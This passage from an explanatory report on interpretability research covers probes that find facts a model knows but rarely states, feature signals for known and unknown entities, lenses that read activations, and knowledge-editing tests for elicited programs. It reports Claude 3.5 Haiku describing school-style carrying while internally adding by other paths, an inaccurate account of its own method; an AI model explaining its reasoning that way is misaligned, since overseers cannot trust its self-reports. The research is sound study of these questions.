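| ***K*** | | **3/8** | **5/8** | **8/8** |

Pairing each of the two correct answers with each of the four incorrect ones gives eight pairs. Gemma would usually answer "BMW", but the probe ranks both correct answers above all the wrong ones, so *K* is perfect. A perfect *K* doesn't mean certainty, though, since the probe gave "Volvo" only 0.080, barely more than "BMW Group".

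The study tested Gemma, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B on about 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors, whose answers are hard to guess. Each model generated 1,000 random answers per question plus its single most likely one, and the researchers added the correct answer if it was missing. In all 12 combinations of model and relation, the probe had a higher *K* than the best external score. The average relative gap was 40%, equivalent to a rise from 0.50 to 0.70. The gap was 57% for Gemma but only 14% for Llama.

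For 56% of the questions, none of the model's 1,000 answers was right. For 9% of all questions, the model never generated the correct answer, but the probe ranked it first once the researchers added it. Repeating a crawl would therefore probably not recover these facts. A probe can't recover them alone either, because it only ranks answers that someone supplies. Choosing the generated answer that the probe ranked first raised accuracy from 21.2% to 23.7%. With the missing correct answers added, accuracy reached 32.0%.

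Hidden facts matter to an inspector checking for private information, since Gekhman and colleagues warn that hidden knowledge may surface unexpectedly. An inspector who wants to predict the model's answers can mostly ignore them.

### Did the probe learn the facts itself?

A probe is trained on labelled answers, so it might learn to do the task without using the model's knowledge. Hernandez and colleagues raise this objection to probes in general, and it is one reason they calculated their linear functions directly from the network.

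Gekhman and colleagues trained the probe on 2,000 questions and removed any that also appeared in the test. For questions about marriages, they also made sure that no subject of a training question was the answer to a test question, or vice versa. They trained mostly on questions the model could answer, using one correct and one incorrect answer from the model itself for each. This makes it harder for the probe to succeed just by detecting which questions are easy for the model.

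The probe therefore can't have memorised who is married to whom in the test, but it could still have learned general patterns. In the Volvo example, a probe that gave higher scores to answers sharing a word with the question would also have ranked both correct answers first. The researchers excluded questions that contained the full correct answer, but "Volvo Buses" only partly overlaps with "Volvo B58". A useful check would be to train the same probe on a copy of the network with random weights, as Zhong and colleagues did with prompts for BERT. If that probe did almost as well, the gap would be weak evidence about the model.

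The definition requires the internal score to beat every possible external score, but the researchers tested only three. The probe also had 2,000 labelled examples to learn from, while the external scores had none. P(True) did better than the other two external scores in every case and is the reason Llama's gap is small, so a better way of asking might narrow Gemma's gap too. The results are good evidence that these models encode more than they usually say, but the 40% figure may overstate how much they encode that questioning could never reveal.

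A probe also doesn't show whether the network uses the information the probe detects. To find out, researchers have to change the activations and see whether the network's output changes.

### Signals for known and unknown names

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, did this for a signal that could help an extractor tell recalled facts from invented ones. They prompted two Gemma 2 models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right and as unknown if it got every fact wrong, and they discarded the rest.

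They then analysed the activations with a *sparse autoencoder*, a tool that breaks an activation down into a few patterns from a large dictionary. They scored each pattern by the share of known names on which it was active minus the share of unknown names on which it was active. Some patterns were active almost only on known names and others almost only on unknown ones, whatever the type of entity. One "unknown" pattern responded to the misspelled name "Michael Joordan" and to the nonexistent film "20 Angry Men". The clearest patterns were in the middle layers, and the researchers found similar ones in Llama 3.1 8B.

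The patterns also influence the answers. Ferrando and colleagues gave the smaller Gemma chat model 100 questions about unknown entities. The model declined to answer nearly all of them when they strengthened the "unknown" pattern, and far fewer when they removed that pattern from the weights. Adding the "unknown" pattern also made the model decline to answer about a famous basketball player. Strengthening the "known" pattern made it invent facts about Wilson Brown, a player who doesn't exist. These changes were large, about twice the size of the normal activations, and the effects were weaker in the larger Gemma and in Llama.

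The "unknown" pattern seems to work by interfering with recall. It reduces the attention that normally extracts facts from the subject, the third step Geva and colleagues described.

An extractor with access to activations could record these signals for every subject. If the "unknown" pattern were active on "Elsa Norrvinge", the inspector would have good reason to distrust all the lines about her. This signal could flag particular entries, whereas adding invented names to a crawl only estimates how often the model makes things up. But the signal applies to the name and not to each claim, so it wouldn't catch an invented birthday for a well-known person. It also can't fully separate knowledge from guessing because, as the researchers acknowledge, their definition of "known" counts two lucky guesses as knowledge.

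### Stating one method and using another

An elicited rule can match a model's behaviour closely without describing how the network works. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) reports a clear example in how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59.

When asked how it got 95, Claude described the method taught in school: add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, then add the tens. But the researchers found two paths working at the same time inside the network. One estimated the sum's approximate size, and the other worked out the last digit from the 6 and the 9. Together they gave 95. Claude's explanation presumably came from the many descriptions of addition in its training text.

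A program built from Claude's explanation would be completely accurate, since carrying always gives the right sum. It would also predict Claude's answers well as long as Claude adds correctly. But it would have poor internal fidelity. Even Claude's mistakes might not reveal which method it used, because forgetting to carry and estimating ten too low would both give 85.

This example covers one simple task in an old model, so it can't show how often stated rules differ from internal ones. Anthropic also says its method reveals only part of what happens inside Claude. Still, the example is a strong reason not to treat a good match with behaviour as evidence about the mechanism.

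### Putting activations into words

Several tools turn activations into readable words. The simplest is the *logit lens*, the early prediction that Geva and colleagues used. Patchscopes, a 2024 tool, inserts an activation into a different prompt and has the model continue the text. Because the model generates this continuation, it may contain reconstructions, like any other answer.

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) introduced the *Jacobian lens*. This method measures how slight changes to an activation affect what the model goes on to output, averaged over a large collection of text. Multiplying an activation by the resulting matrix gives a list of words that the model is ready to use, even if they never appear in the answer.

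The Anthropic researchers compare these representations to a *global workspace*, a term from a neuroscience theory in which a small part of the brain's activity becomes available for reasoning and speech while the rest remains automatic. *A global workspace in language models* (Anthropic, 2026) draws the same contrast between thoughts that people can describe and automatic processes such as keeping their balance. *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (Dehaene and Naccache, 2026) describes what the researchers found as a reportable part of the activity in a band of middle layers.

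If the model can put only some of its representations into words, an elicited program may miss rules that the model follows but can't report, however good the questions are. The two paths that Claude used for addition may be an example.

Rohweder and colleagues adapted the Jacobian lens to subjects of a particular type, such as countries or people. Their *entity lens* gives the words that the model associates with a subject under the prompt "is known for". For Russia, these can include "vodka" and "Kremlin". The lens is a poor way to collect triples, because it doesn't give the relation and finds only some of the facts. Its top five words included the right country for 71% of cities, the right capital for 42% of countries, and the right father for 1% of people.

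These tools are therefore more useful for checking a program than for writing one. An inspector who sees "Holocaust" among the top words for the actor Barry Sobel has reason to check whether the other lines about him describe someone else.

### Changing a fact and eliciting again

The most direct test of an elicited program is to change a fact in the weights, elicit the program again and check whether the right clauses change. Researchers already have methods for *knowledge editing*, which adjust a model's weights to replace one fact with another. For the whale program, a full test would go like this:

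1. Elicit the program several times from the original model, and ask directly whether whales have gills.
2. Edit the weights so that the model answers that whales are mammals, without training it on anything about gills.
3. Elicit the program again with the same prompts, and repeat the direct question in a fresh conversation.
4. Check that `fish(whale)` has gone, that the answer about gills has changed, and that unrelated clauses have stayed the same.

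The direct question is essential. Once `fish(whale)` is gone, Prolog can no longer derive `has_gills(whale)`, whatever the language model would answer.

The repeated runs are also necessary because programs vary by chance, as the results of Giordano and Razniewski's identical crawls did. If the model answers that whales have gills in nine of ten conversations before the edit and eight of ten afterwards, the difference is no evidence of a connection. A fall from nine to one would be evidence, provided that editing an unrelated fact didn't have the same effect.

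*Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (2023) tests part of this. A *ripple effect* is a change in related facts that should follow from an edit. For example, if an edit moves a company's headquarters from Paris to Rome, the model should also answer that the company is based in Italy. The paper introduced a set of tests, RippleEdits, and found that the leading editing methods often failed to produce such changes.

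A failure is hard to interpret. The network may have stored the two facts separately, in which case an elicited rule that connects them misdescribes the network. Or the edit may have changed only the answer to one kind of question, without changing the underlying belief. To distinguish these explanations, researchers could first try the edit on a model in which they had planted a fact and knew which answers depended on it.

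A success can also be misleading, because the answer about gills might change just because its representation is close to the one for fish. *Efficiently Quantifying and Mitigating Ripple Effects in Model Editing* (2024) examines unwanted changes to other knowledge and attributes ripple effects mainly to correlations between representations. The test therefore has to include nearby facts that shouldn't change, such as the fact that whales live in the sea.

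The editing method also matters. *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (2026) cites ChainEdit, which uses logical rules to spread an edit to its consequences. This may help keep a model consistent, but it would spoil this test. If ChainEdit itself applied the rule that fish have gills, the changed answer would show only that ChainEdit had worked.

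A successful edit also doesn't show where the network stored the original fact. Geva and colleagues cite Hase and colleagues, who changed facts by editing weights in different places from where tests had located those facts. This is a minor problem for checking a program, since the inspector mainly wants to know which answers change together.

A version of the test that takes less work would change the activations instead of the weights, as Hernandez and colleagues did to make a model say that Miles Davis played the guitar instead of the trumpet. An inspector could then ask the model whether Davis's instrument has strings. The change lasts for only one answer, so it does no permanent damage, but it works only for relations with a suitable linear function.

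It is unclear whether anyone has run the full test on a whole elicited program. RippleEdits edits one fact at a time and checks selected facts up to two steps away, which is much less than eliciting all the clauses again. Outsiders can't run the test on GPTKB because OpenAI hasn't released the weights of the models behind it. A small crawl of an open model would be a practical start. Llama 3.3's crawl about ancient Babylon was short enough that a researcher could probably repeat it several times before and after an edit.
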